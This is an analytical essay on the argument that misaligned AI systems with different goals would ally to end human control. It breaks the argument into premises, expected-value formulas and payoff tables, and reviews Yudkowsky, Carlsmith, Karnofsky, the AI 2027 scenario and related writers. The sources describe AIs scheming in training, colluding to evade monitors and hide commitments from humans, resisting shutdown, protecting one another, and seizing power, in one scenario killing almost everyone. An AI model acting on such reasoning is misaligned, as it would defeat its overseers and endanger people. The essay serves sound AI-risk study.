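# The argument that misaligned AI systems would ally against humanity

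## The claim and the ideas it rests on

According to the alliance argument, misaligned AIs with different goals would join forces against humans as a common obstacle. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) uses it to argue against the hope that people might stay in control by playing AI systems off against each other. That hope rests on the idea that if the goals of future AI systems conflict with human goals, they will probably conflict with one another too.

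In an invented example, one company has built an AI to discover proteins, and training has left it with the goal of cataloguing as many protein structures as possible, useful or not. A second company's AI trades shares and aims to make the number in one particular account as large as possible. The goals are unrelated, but the systems are rivals because both could use the same computers and electricity. Staff at the two companies can switch off either system or retrain it until its goal is gone. The protein AI could carry on with its job, report the trading AI to the humans in the hope of getting something in return, or offer the trading AI a bargain in which they end human control together and then divide the computers. According to the alliance argument, it would offer the bargain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, has made the same prediction about 20 superintelligences,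 meaning AIs far more capable than any human.

### Misalignment, power and takeover

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with what humans want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes misalignment from incompetence, using the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market. If the system misjudges a share price while trying to make money, that is a failure of competence. Its behaviour is misaligned only if the problem is what it is trying to do. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

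Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten human control. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of them. People in the other town might be seriously harmed, but the AI does not try to gain influence or stop engineers from correcting it.

The usual explanation of why odd goals would lead to a struggle over power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The protein AI cannot catalogue anything once it is switched off, and the trading AI cannot pursue its goal either. Carlsmith's list of such means, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also includes keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the same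 thesis, that power, resources and the ability to survive will raise an AI's chances of achieving almost any goal.

Carlsmith's example of the effect in a simple system is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated room containing blocks and ramps. The designers rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding it. They didn't reward either team for handling the objects, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders even locked away ramps that were of little direct use to them, because the seekers could use the ramps to climb over walls. So an agent can have a reason to take something merely because an opponent could use it.

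The experiment shows that the pattern can occur in a setting where nobody was trying to prevent it. Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false of many real systems. Training might, for instance, produce AIs with bad goals that never consider plans for gaining power. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, she found too little to be very confident either that AIs seeking power for misaligned ends are a major existential danger or that they are not.

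Takeover means AI systems ending human control over the world's main decisions and resources, by force or otherwise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly describes it as humanity's loss of control over its own future. Neither description requires that humans die out or that one AI ends up in charge. Carlsmith gives the example of chimpanzees, which have very little say in what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the world.

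A multipolar world is one with several powerful AI systems, none of which could overpower all the others alone. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, contrast it with a "unipolar" outcome, in which a single system shapes the future. Competition between companies could produce a multipolar world. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that a few companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and builds a scenario in which two developers trail the leader by only a month. Ruthenis mentions that a single company might also run several AIs as a safety measure.

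### The six premises

Stated in full, the alliance argument has six premises.

1. Several misaligned AIs exist, none dominates the others, and together they could overpower humans.
2. Each of these AIs gains if human control ends, even if it must share the result.
3. An alliance that leaves humans out is the best stable alliance open to them.
4. The AIs can make an agreement with one another that humans cannot join.
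5. Taking from humans pays the AIs better than trading with them.
6. The AIs can act together before humans stop them.

If all six hold, and the AIs act on their interests, the conclusion is that they would combine and take over.

It helps to look at the choice from the side of one AI. In a 2025 essay on when AIs would have reason to seek power, Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best plan that involves no such thing. The comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI values what it would win, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how content it is with the alternative. A rough formula for joining an alliance would be

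p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > N

where p is the chance that the alliance succeeds, S is the value to this AI of its share, F is the value of a failed attempt, C is the cost (by the AI's own lights) of the steps required, and N is the value of the best alternative. Carlsmith does not assume that AIs calculate expected values in this strict way, so the formula simplifies his framework.

Suppose the protein AI values complete control at 100 and half of it at 50. Failure is worth nothing to it, continued service under humans is worth 10, and it has no scruples, so C is zero. It should join if it puts the chance of success above 20 per cent. If humans make continued service worth 30, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, even though the AI's goal hasn't changed.

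Most of the premises are claims about the terms of this formula. Premise 2 is that S, an AI's share once the AIs have divided the gains, is still worth more than what it has while humans are in control. Carlsmith notes that a deal among AIs with different values will often reduce what each of them gets. In a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, two AIs alone would have nothing to bargain about, so premise 2 requires that they can gain something from a third party. Premises 3 and 5 keep N low by holding that the alternatives are worth less, though the best of them might be an alliance with some humans against the other AI, or peaceful trade with everyone. Premises 1, 4 and 6 concern p, which depends on whether the AIs have the combined strength, can reach a deal and trust it, and can carry it out in time.

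Premise 3 requires a stable alliance because winning is of little use to a member whose partners will destroy it soon afterward. The alliance must be a self-enforcing coalition, meaning a winning group in which no part is both able and inclined to turn on the rest. The premise is also comparative, because even if an alliance of AIs were profitable and stable, one that included humans might be better still. The forum comment *Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?* raises this question. Carlsmith likewise asks anyone who predicts a joint takeover to explain why the AIs would choose it over continued cooperation with humans who end up with a real share of power.

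The argument needs all six premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be about 74 per cent. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith applied this method to a different six-premise argument and estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warned that the claims in such a chain are imprecise and the probabilities subjective. His six premises do not include an alliance, because he counts the total power that AIs seize, whether or not they cooperate.

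### Claims that resemble it

Much of the older literature on AI risk is about one AI that takes over alone. Bostrom calls this AI's position a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. An AI with that lead needs no partners, so it has no reason to share anything, and premises 3 and 4 are irrelevant. Evidence that one system could pull far ahead of the rest would therefore weaken the alliance argument, even though it would strengthen the case for worrying about AI.

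AIs might also cooperate because they want the same things. The blogger xuenay (2016) describes a group of AIs that share goals, most likely because one actor created them all, and that put the group's interest above their own. It may be hard to say whether such a group is many AIs or one AI with many parts. Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that are "on the same team" from AIs that have different long-term goals and cooperate as part of a deal. The alliance argument is about the second kind. Copies of one AI could be either kind, because each copy of a selfish system might want power for itself. Carlsmith compares this to cloning a psychopathic egoist.

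Humans might also be harmed as bystanders. If the protein AI and the trading AI fought over the electricity supply, a city could lose power, with disastrous results for its people, even though neither system had planned to harm them. Proof that AIs would fight one another would therefore refute the alliance argument, but it wouldn't show that people were safe.

In the argument, misaligned AIs would form an alliance of convenience. Evan Resnick (2010/11), in *Strange Bedfellows*, a study of American bargaining with such allies, defines this as security cooperation that ideological and geopolitical adversaries begin in response to an overarching threat from a third party. The partners remain adversaries. Mark Haas writes in *Frenemies* that a shared threat pushes states that are ideological enemies together while their differences pull them apart, and that some of these alliances hold while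 others fail. Such an alliance is different from loyalty, because a loyal partner helps even when it no longer benefits from helping. Ruthenis says explicitly that the AIs in the argument have no loyalty to each other.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight AI models and found that all of them sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. This is relevant to whether AIs would side with one another, but a model can protect another without making a bargain or expecting anything in return. By itself, the result is therefore closer to evidence of loyalty, or of some habit learned in training, than of an alliance of convenience.

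A joint takeover could also be more or less deliberate. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) counts an AI as taking part in a takeover only if it chooses its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring a takeover about. Both an open agreement between AIs and a silent understanding, in which each AI acts because it correctly expects the others to act too, would meet that standard, and Carlsmith classes both as coordination. AIs that separately drift into the same conduct would not meet it. For example, a thousand AIs that check one another's work might each learn separately that reporting faults brings it extra checks and no reward, and so all stop reporting. This would look like a conspiracy from outside, but no AI would have chosen its conduct for the sake of a takeover or because of what the others would do.

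In an intermediate case, several AIs deliberately go rogue, but independently. In Carlsmith's example, one company's AI breaks away, and a second company's AI, which people have asked for help, breaks away for its own reasons. Each AI has a plan, but the two are not allied. Anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain why the failures would happen so close together that humans could not deal with the first before the second began.

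### What would count against it

Premise 1 would fail if one AI dominated, or if too few of the powerful AIs were misaligned. How many are misaligned depends partly on how often alignment failures at different companies occur together. Carlsmith points out that if two companies use notably different training methods, one company's AI is more likely to remain aligned when the other's does not. Premise 1 also concerns the strength of the human side, which may include AI tools that have no long-term goals and so nothing to gain from joining a revolt.

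The most direct evidence against premise 2 would be AIs whose goals a takeover does not serve. An AI that cares only about finishing a piece of code in the next ten minutes has no time to acquire the world's computers and use them. An AI with longer-term goals might still do well enough under human control that trying to get more would not be worth the risk.

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay describes a case in which premise 3 would fail. AIs that are partly aligned with humanity would form a natural coalition centred on human interests, and the fully misaligned ones might then combine against it. Alliances would form, but the main division would put some AIs on the same side as humans. Premise 4 would fail if humans could join a binding agreement on the same terms as the AIs, or if the AIs could not make binding agreements even with one another. Premise 5 would be less plausible if trade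 with humans brought the AIs lasting gains larger than what they could seize, minus what they would lose in seizing it. Premise 6 would fail if humans could reliably detect and stop the first moves.

Some findings are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem. The argument already assumes that AIs distrust one another, so finding such distrust does not refute it. A war among AIs after a takeover is also compatible with the argument, unless the AIs could see the war coming. In that case, each would have valued its share less before the takeover, and premise 3 would be in doubt. An AI that reports another's misconduct because its instructions say so reveals little about what it would do if it had more to gain by staying silent. A better test would give AIs different goals and a real gain from staying silent together, then check whether any of them accepts a human offer to inform on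 the rest.

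## How writers on AI risk have put the argument

### The statements of 2022

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He writes that this situation has a "natural and obvious equilibrium" in which the 20 cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. His reason is that humans can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence, so they can't take part in agreements that depend on doing so.

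In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Many situations have more than one. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. So even if an alliance of the 20 would hold once it existed, the AIs wouldn't necessarily end up in it. The alliance would also have to be a focal point, an outcome that each AI settles on because it expects the others to do the same. The phrase "natural and obvious" amounts to this claim, but point 34 contains no argument for it.

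Point 35 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" is about using one AI to check another's work. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only paperclips checking designs made by an AI that wants only staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with the checker if the designs got through, and the checker could verify this commitment. He concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. If so, the number of AIs would make little difference to humans.

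Yudkowsky is therefore arguing mainly for premise 4, that the AIs can make an agreement that humans cannot join. Elsewhere in his list, he supports part of premise 1 by arguing that developers will probably fail to align the first very capable systems and that humans would lose a conflict with them. He takes for granted that the AIs would do better by dividing the world among themselves than by including humans.

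The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the list point by point later that month. He agreed with point 34 but thought it would not persuade anyone who doubted it, and that Yudkowsky should have made it longer. A reader then asked for the missing argument. The reader suggested that if AI develops gradually, AIs will operate under human laws and norms at every stage, and by the time they are superintelligent, they will have settled ways of cooperating that still include people.

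Another commenter replied with several scenarios. All begin with AIs that trade peacefully and obey human law only because none is strong enough to overthrow humans. Each AI has a goal that would lead it to destroy anyone with a different goal if it could do so safely. Then one AI develops a technology that can kill all humans and destroy its rivals, and it takes over alone.

In the first variation, the technology works against humans but not against rival AIs. The commenter expects the AI to kill the humans anyway and then go on cooperating or competing with the other AIs. In the second, the technology also works against AIs, but its owner has bound itself not to use it on any agent that can confirm this promise by inspecting the owner's code and has verifiably made the same promise. Some AIs might meet these conditions, but humans would not. In the last variation, which needs no new technology,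 the AIs' collective power outgrows humanity's, and they agree to cooperate with agents of similar intelligence against weaker ones.

Only the last two variations are versions of the alliance argument. An AI that kills the humans because its rivals are too strong to attack does so without any agreement among the AIs. The pact against weaker agents also has a problem, because an AI that expected to fall behind would have to worry about becoming the next target.

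The reader replied that common law is hard to change even when individuals would prefer something else. The commenter thought that AIs could negotiate new rules, to take effect once the humans were dead. Neither explained how a group of AIs would move from the old rules to the new ones, or what would protect the first AI to propose the change. The commenter had a better answer to the reader's suspicion that the scenarios assumed a sudden leap in AI. Humans invented nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge, without any sudden change in their brains, so a decisive weapon could also appear even if AI improves gradually.

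Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set aside the question of motive in an essay the same year. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He wanted to show that such AIs could win even if they were no more intelligent than people.

His calculation relies on the fact that training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that around 2036 someone would train a single system that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. The computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of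 the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, which might bring their number into the billions.

Karnofsky argues that if the AIs are willing to coordinate against humans, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of each side. This supports the part of premise 1 that concerns combined strength, and it is his answer to the hope that spreading AI among many companies and governments would create a balance of power. He also gives some support to premise 6, that AIs can act before humans stop them, by comparing the AIs to a population that avoids isolated, doomed revolts and then rises quickly when it sees a real chance of winning.

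Karnofsky's calculation doesn't show that the AIs would cooperate with one another. Its several hundred million AIs are copies of one system, which may find it much easier to coordinate than rival systems with different goals would. Although his essay assumes a conflict between AIs and humanity, Karnofsky thinks the AIs might recruit human allies, partly through sincere promises to treat them better after a takeover.

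### Coordination as an open question

Carlsmith examines the step that Karnofsky stipulated. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), he asks whether AIs might scheme, meaning fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. In the usual account, an AI schemes to keep its goals intact until it can act on them. If training would change its goals anyway, it no longer has that reason. Carlsmith considers whether it might still scheme on behalf of another AI with different goals, if that AI would do the same for it.

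In his example, a future model called GPT-6 has a chance to help a later model, GPT-8, escape human control. GPT-8 may not exist yet, so the two can't negotiate. Once GPT-8 has escaped, it has already received the help and could refuse to give GPT-6 anything in return. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because nobody can hold a party to its promise once that party's power or incentives change.

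In Yudkowsky's solution, GPT-6 helps GPT-8 only if it predicts that GPT-8 will return the favour, and GPT-8 returns it because it understands that the help depended on this prediction. Carlsmith compares this to a thought experiment called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she can tell from his face that he will pay her when they arrive. If she sees that he would keep his money once he was safe, she leaves him there.

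AIs that exist at the same time might be able to check each other's commitments directly. Carlsmith points out that, with neural networks like today's, one AI would have to rewrite its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that they contained the commitment. The other would need methods for reading those weights well enough to confirm it. The AIs would probably also have to hide these methods from humans. Carlsmith considers the first two requirements especially demanding for systems only somewhat more capable than people.

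Carlsmith doesn't try to settle how feasible such coordination is. He writes that if it came easily to misaligned AIs, it would be a big problem for human efforts to keep power. But he thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that AIs will be able to make these commitments, and that uniting against humans will be their obvious strategy despite the power humans hold at the start. He suspects Yudkowsky has in mind AIs vastly more capable than people, and he isn't sure the same reasoning applies to somewhat superhuman AIs in a world humans still control. Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, also from 2023, tries to do without such exotic commitments and relies on AIs' advantages in ordinary communication.

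AIs might also work together because they want similar things, which worries Carlsmith more than most of the alternatives he discusses. He expects a model's values to resemble those of its successor, or of a rival company's model, more than those of any given human, though different training could make the models' values diverge. AIs might instead value an AI takeover for its own sake, out of something like group loyalty. Unlike instrumental convergence, this explanation requires the AIs to have a specific goal, and Carlsmith asks why anyone should expect training to produce it.

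### A treaty between two AIs

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a bargain between AIs in detail. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has evidence that its most capable AI, Agent-4, is working against it, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. A Chinese company's AI, DeepCent-2, is months behind and also misaligned. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs want different things, so they "aren't trivially allies", but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

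Each AI then warns its own government about the other country's weapons. The arms race that follows puts the AIs in charge of factories, robots and much of the military. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. It is officially supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

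In the scenario, rivals can trust such a deal because an AI that knows how to build a successor that reliably follows a set of instructions can also build one that follows a treaty. Both sides then replace their old systems gradually while monitoring each other. If one side broke the treaty when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, along with all of its opponent's. Betrayal therefore becomes more dangerous as the replacement goes on. The mechanism is weakest at the beginning, when a traitor would have few of its own machines to fight.

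This is an argument for premise 4, because human leaders sign the treaty and monitor the replacement but can't tell whose goals the new system has. The scenario also illustrates premise 6, because humans approve nearly every step that makes them weaker. It's less clear why Agent-5 would share anything with a less capable rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the AIs didn't want to have to fight each other. Agent-5 had also decided against an open coup because humans might still have switched it off, so it may have had reason to share with a rival that could expose it.

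According to *AI 2027 Response*, the plan for a joint successor may be impractical because a model's values are bound up with its whole architecture, and extracting them might take too much computation. The AIs might prefer to fight, or to agree on a "probabilistic elimination contract", a kind of Russian roulette. The protein AI values half of the world half as much as all of it, so it would consider an even chance of complete control as good as a guaranteed half, and the AIs would not have to combine their goals in a new system. But the loser would have to accept its own elimination, and that promise would be much harder to enforce than an agreement to build a joint successor.

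Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and also wrote an ending in which humans stay in control. They acknowledge that their uncertainty grows as the AIs in the story become more capable than people. A scenario like this can show that a series of events is coherent, but it is poor evidence that the events are likely, because each added detail could turn out differently.

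### Cities ruled by children and mice

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with his colleague Nate Soares in an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children officially govern. The sociopaths belong to factions that fight one another, which helps the children. The children also have a chest of treasure and use it to reward any sociopath who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the children to lose power soon after the sociopaths become able to take the chest.

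Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the children want the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths a pittance. The ritual represents a plan to have misaligned AIs work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. If the plan succeeded, those AIs would never have another chance to seize power, so they expect the AIs to look hardest for ways to collude when the work is almost finished.

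The ritual adds a deadline to the argument. When the protein AI valued continued service under humans at 10, it needed more than a 20 per cent chance of success to join an alliance. If it expects to be left with only 1 once humans have an aligned superintelligence, it needs only a chance above 2 per cent. That lower threshold depends on how little the AI expects to be left with.

The city of sociopaths analogy is a good argument that the children's rule would not last, but a weaker argument that the sociopaths would ally with each other. When a real kingdom had a child monarch, an adult regent often ruled in the child's name. One faction of sociopaths might likewise take control of the children and use their authority against the other factions, in which case the children would lose their power without the sociopaths ever uniting.

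The sociopaths in the analogy also have advantages that AIs might lack. They share a language, understand what other people want and can presumably meet without the children noticing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that today's AIs can already communicate in ways that humans have trouble detecting. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion is difficult.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice have the legal power to make all the big decisions. The mice own most of the property, and they choose by running across a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would end up with almost all the power. One can see that the arrangement is unstable without knowing when the revolution would come or what form of government would follow.

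This is a useful point about prediction and about how little legal title protects an owner who can't enforce it. Its strength depends on how closely the gap between humans and AIs resembles the gap between mice and humans. Unlike mice, humans can negotiate, make threats and hire others to defend them, and they might have some AIs on their side. The people in the city also wouldn't need an alliance, because each of them could ignore the mice.

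Yudkowsky and Soares give a separate argument for cooperation among AIs. They say AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anything that belongs to humans, just as people don't consider a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. To establish trust, AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or build a third AI to represent them jointly. Humans couldn't join in because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. This argument supports premise 4 and the part of premise 5 about an AI's reputation after it steals from humans.

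Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident about premise 1. They think a single AI might dominate its competitors, or several might merge into one, but they say it is hard to predict whether either will happen. Other writers accept that there may be several superintelligences but expect a better result for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest in *The Polarity Problem* that humans are less likely to lose power in a world with several superintelligences than in a world with only one. The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Matthew Barnett doubt that the main conflict would be between AIs and humans.

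### A bargain that includes some humans

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 expects its American developers to shut it down, so it arranges for a copy of itself to reach DeepCent in China. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and decides to cooperate. The two systems then combine their operations so closely that neither can seize power alone.

In the scenario, each AI would do best by cooperating while that was useful and then betraying its partner once it was strong enough to take over alone. Neither gets the opportunity because they depend on each other, so the alliance is stable, but it isn't yet strong enough to be a self-enforcing coalition.

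By December of the scenario, the two AIs control weapons in several countries, but they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent. The United States has an aligned AI, Elara-3, and enough computing power to make it far more capable than either of them. So they offer Elara-3 a deal. It may do as it likes with Earth, while the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, gets 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 gets 25 per cent. Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

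If all of space is worth 100 to the two misaligned AIs together, and failure is worth nothing, a 10 per cent chance of taking everything is worth 10, while the deal gives them 75. They can ask for that much partly because Elara-3 is anxious to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

Premise 3, that an alliance without humans is the AIs' best stable option, is therefore true only for a while in this story. Premise 4 is still partly true. The negotiators are all AIs, and although Elara-3 tells the White House about the terms, most governments believe they are signing only an arms-control treaty. Humans get a share only because Elara-3, which is loyal to some of them, negotiates for it.

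The AI Futures Project made alignment slightly easier in this scenario than in the earlier one, which helps explain why humans have such a representative. The author also thinks it plausible that the deal would break down and the misaligned AIs would then attempt a takeover. His main reason for choosing the ending in which the deal holds was that it was easier to model.

### Strong, conditional and stipulated versions

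In the strong versions of the argument, an alliance is the natural result of having several misaligned and very capable AIs. In the conditional versions, it depends on further facts, such as whether the AIs can trust one another's promises. Karnofsky assumes an alliance for the sake of argument to examine something else.

| Version | Main point in its favour | What it assumes or leaves open | Type |
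|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Humans cannot join the AIs' agreement (premise 4) | Several misaligned AIs exist, and they gain by leaving humans out | Strong |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | AIs together could overpower humans (premise 1) | The AIs coordinate | Stipulated |
| *Scheming AIs* | An AI could gain by helping another with different goals (premise 2) | Whether the other AI would repay it | Conditional |
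| *AI 2027* | A joint successor could enforce a deal (premise 4) | AIs can build successors that reliably follow a treaty | Conditional |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AIs can trust one another while taking from humans (premises 4 and 5) | Several AIs of similar ability exist | Strong |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Mutual dependence can hold an alliance together (premise 3) | Whether a takeover is likely enough to succeed | Conditional |

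Much of the disagreement between the strong and conditional versions is about how capable the AIs are. Yudkowsky has in mind systems that can verify one another's promises and have little to fear from humans. Carlsmith considers systems somewhat more capable than people, in a world where people still own the computers and command the armies. Both could be right about the systems they describe. In that case, the risk of an alliance against humanity would depend largely on whether several misaligned AIs still existed by the time alliances became easy.

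None of these writers says much about premise 2, that each AI would gain from a takeover even if it had to share the result. The 2026 scenario comes closest to giving a reason: without an ally, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI would each probably have ended up powerless compared with the United States.

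## Shared interest among AIs with different goals

Premise 2 is that each misaligned AI gains if human control ends, even if it has to share the result. Its main support is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses suggest that AIs built by different developers could have unrelated goals and still want many of the same means. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AIs to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

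People can obstruct both the protein AI and the trading AI by switching them off, retraining them or denying them computers. People also use a great deal of land and energy for things neither AI needs, such as food, homes and transport. So each AI could want human control to end without caring about the other's goal.

AIs that want the same kind of thing have a reason to work together against humans, but they also have a reason to work against each other, just as drivers who all need fuel become competitors when a petrol station is running out.

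### What the AIs could share and what they would have to divide

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. National defence is the standard example. The same army protects companies that compete for customers, and protecting one doesn't make the others less safe.

If people could no longer switch off or retrain AI systems, an AI that works on proteins and one that trades shares would both be safer, and neither would have to give anything up for the other. But they would have to divide energy, matter and computers between them, because a chip that is working on share prices can't work on proteins at the same time.

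In the earlier example, the protein AI valued complete control at 100, half of it at 50 and continued service under humans at 10. Suppose it would value its present computers at 25 if nobody could ever switch it off. Ending human control would then be worth an extra 15 to it, even without any new computers. Getting half of complete control would add another 25. Even if the trading AI insisted on taking all the new computers, the protein AI would be better off than it was under humans.

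That holds only if the trading AI doesn't gain the power to shut the other one down. An AI that escapes human shutdown but depends on a rival for its electricity is still in danger, because the rival could cut it off. If the protein AI saw a 60 per cent chance that its partner would later destroy it, the 25 would fall to 10 and the gain would disappear.

Shared goods also give each AI a reason to leave the work to others. If the protein AI expected the trading AI to stop humans from shutting AIs down without its help, it could stay obedient, risk nothing and still benefit. New computers are a better reward for joining an alliance, because the partners can withhold them from an AI that didn't help, even though they are also the kind of good AIs are most likely to quarrel over.

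Power over decisions is harder to classify. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defines power as the ability to influence which outcomes happen, and notes that power in this sense doesn't have to be rivalrous. In his example, if friends ordering a pizza would all go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But if they want different things and won't defer to each other, one friend can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. Two misaligned AIs are unlikely to defer to each other, so an AI's reason for taking power from humans would usually also be a reason for taking it from its partner.

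### The dispute over constant-sum games

If AIs had to divide everything they wanted between them, they might seem to have nothing to gain from an alliance. In a 2022 online discussion about AI collusion, one commenter argued that two AIs with long-term goals, each wanting to rebuild the galaxy in a very different way, are in a strictly zero-sum game, in which their payoffs always add to zero. The commenter thought that any coalition between them would be temporary, because one AI would overpower the other as soon as it was strong enough.

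Another commenter replied that the AIs could remove the humans and then toss a coin for the universe. If the universe is worth 1 to whichever AI gets it, the coin toss gives each an expected value of 0.5. If humans stay in control, they may switch off both AIs, leaving each with nothing.

| Outcome | Protein AI | Trading AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein AI rules | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trading AI rules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
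| Humans stay in control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint takeover, then a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The AIs' combined payoff is lower when humans stay in control, so the AIs are not in a constant-sum game with each other. They would be if each AI disliked its rival's victory as much as it wanted its own.

| Outcome | Protein AI | Trading AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein AI rules | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Trading AI rules | −1 | 1 | 0 |
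| Humans stay in control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint takeover, then a coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, an even chance of losing cancels out an even chance of winning, so neither AI would take any risk to reach the coin toss.

What decides the matter is how bad a rival's victory is compared with continued human control. Let R be the value to an AI of its rival's victory and N the value of human control, with its own victory still worth 1. The coin toss is better than human control if

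(1 + R) / 2 > N

which is the same as R > 2N − 1. If human control is worth 0.1, the coin toss remains worthwhile unless the rival's victory is worth −0.8 or less. If human control is worth 0.6, the rival's victory would have to be worth more than 0.2.

The first table is closer to the truth for the protein AI and the trading AI. A world run by the trading AI would contain almost no protein research. For the protein AI, this is a little worse than a world where humans have switched it off, because human scientists would still catalogue some useful proteins. But the trading AI's victory would be far less bad for the protein AI than its own victory would be good. The second table would apply only if the rival had a goal like erasing every record of a protein structure.

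Yudkowsky thinks that AIs can gain from cooperating unless their goals are exact opposites or similarly unusual. He also thinks that deliberately making such a pair would take far more control over AI goals than current training methods provide. The first commenter objected that inverting a goal is mathematically easy, for example by turning an AI that maximises paperclips into one that minimises them. That would be true if the goal were written as a formula, but developers don't have such a formula for the goals of a trained neural network.

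The first commenter also said that an AI cares only about whether it gets the universe, so it would be equally unhappy if its rival got it or if nobody did. But the first table is based on that assumption, and the coin toss is attractive there. The disagreement was instead about the row in which humans stay in control. The commenter thought that someone would eventually control everything, and counted humans as a third contender. If humans get 1 when they win, the total for all three players is always 1, so the game is constant-sum. But any two players can still gain at the expense of the third, and the commenter thought those two could just as easily be the humans and one AI.

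A better defense of the pessimistic view of alliances treats human control as a lasting obstacle, at least for an AI acting alone. Premise 2 depends on this assumption. If each AI already expected an even chance of replacing humans without its rival's help, human control would be worth 0.5 to it because of what would probably follow, and the coin toss would add nothing.

The argument can hold even if the alliance later breaks down. Suppose the two AIs expect to fight after the takeover, are evenly matched, and expect the war to destroy 40 per cent of what they are fighting over. Each has an expected payoff of 0.3, which is still more than the 0.1 it would get under human control. An AI with only a 10 per cent chance of winning the war would have an expected payoff of 0.06, so it should stay out of the alliance.

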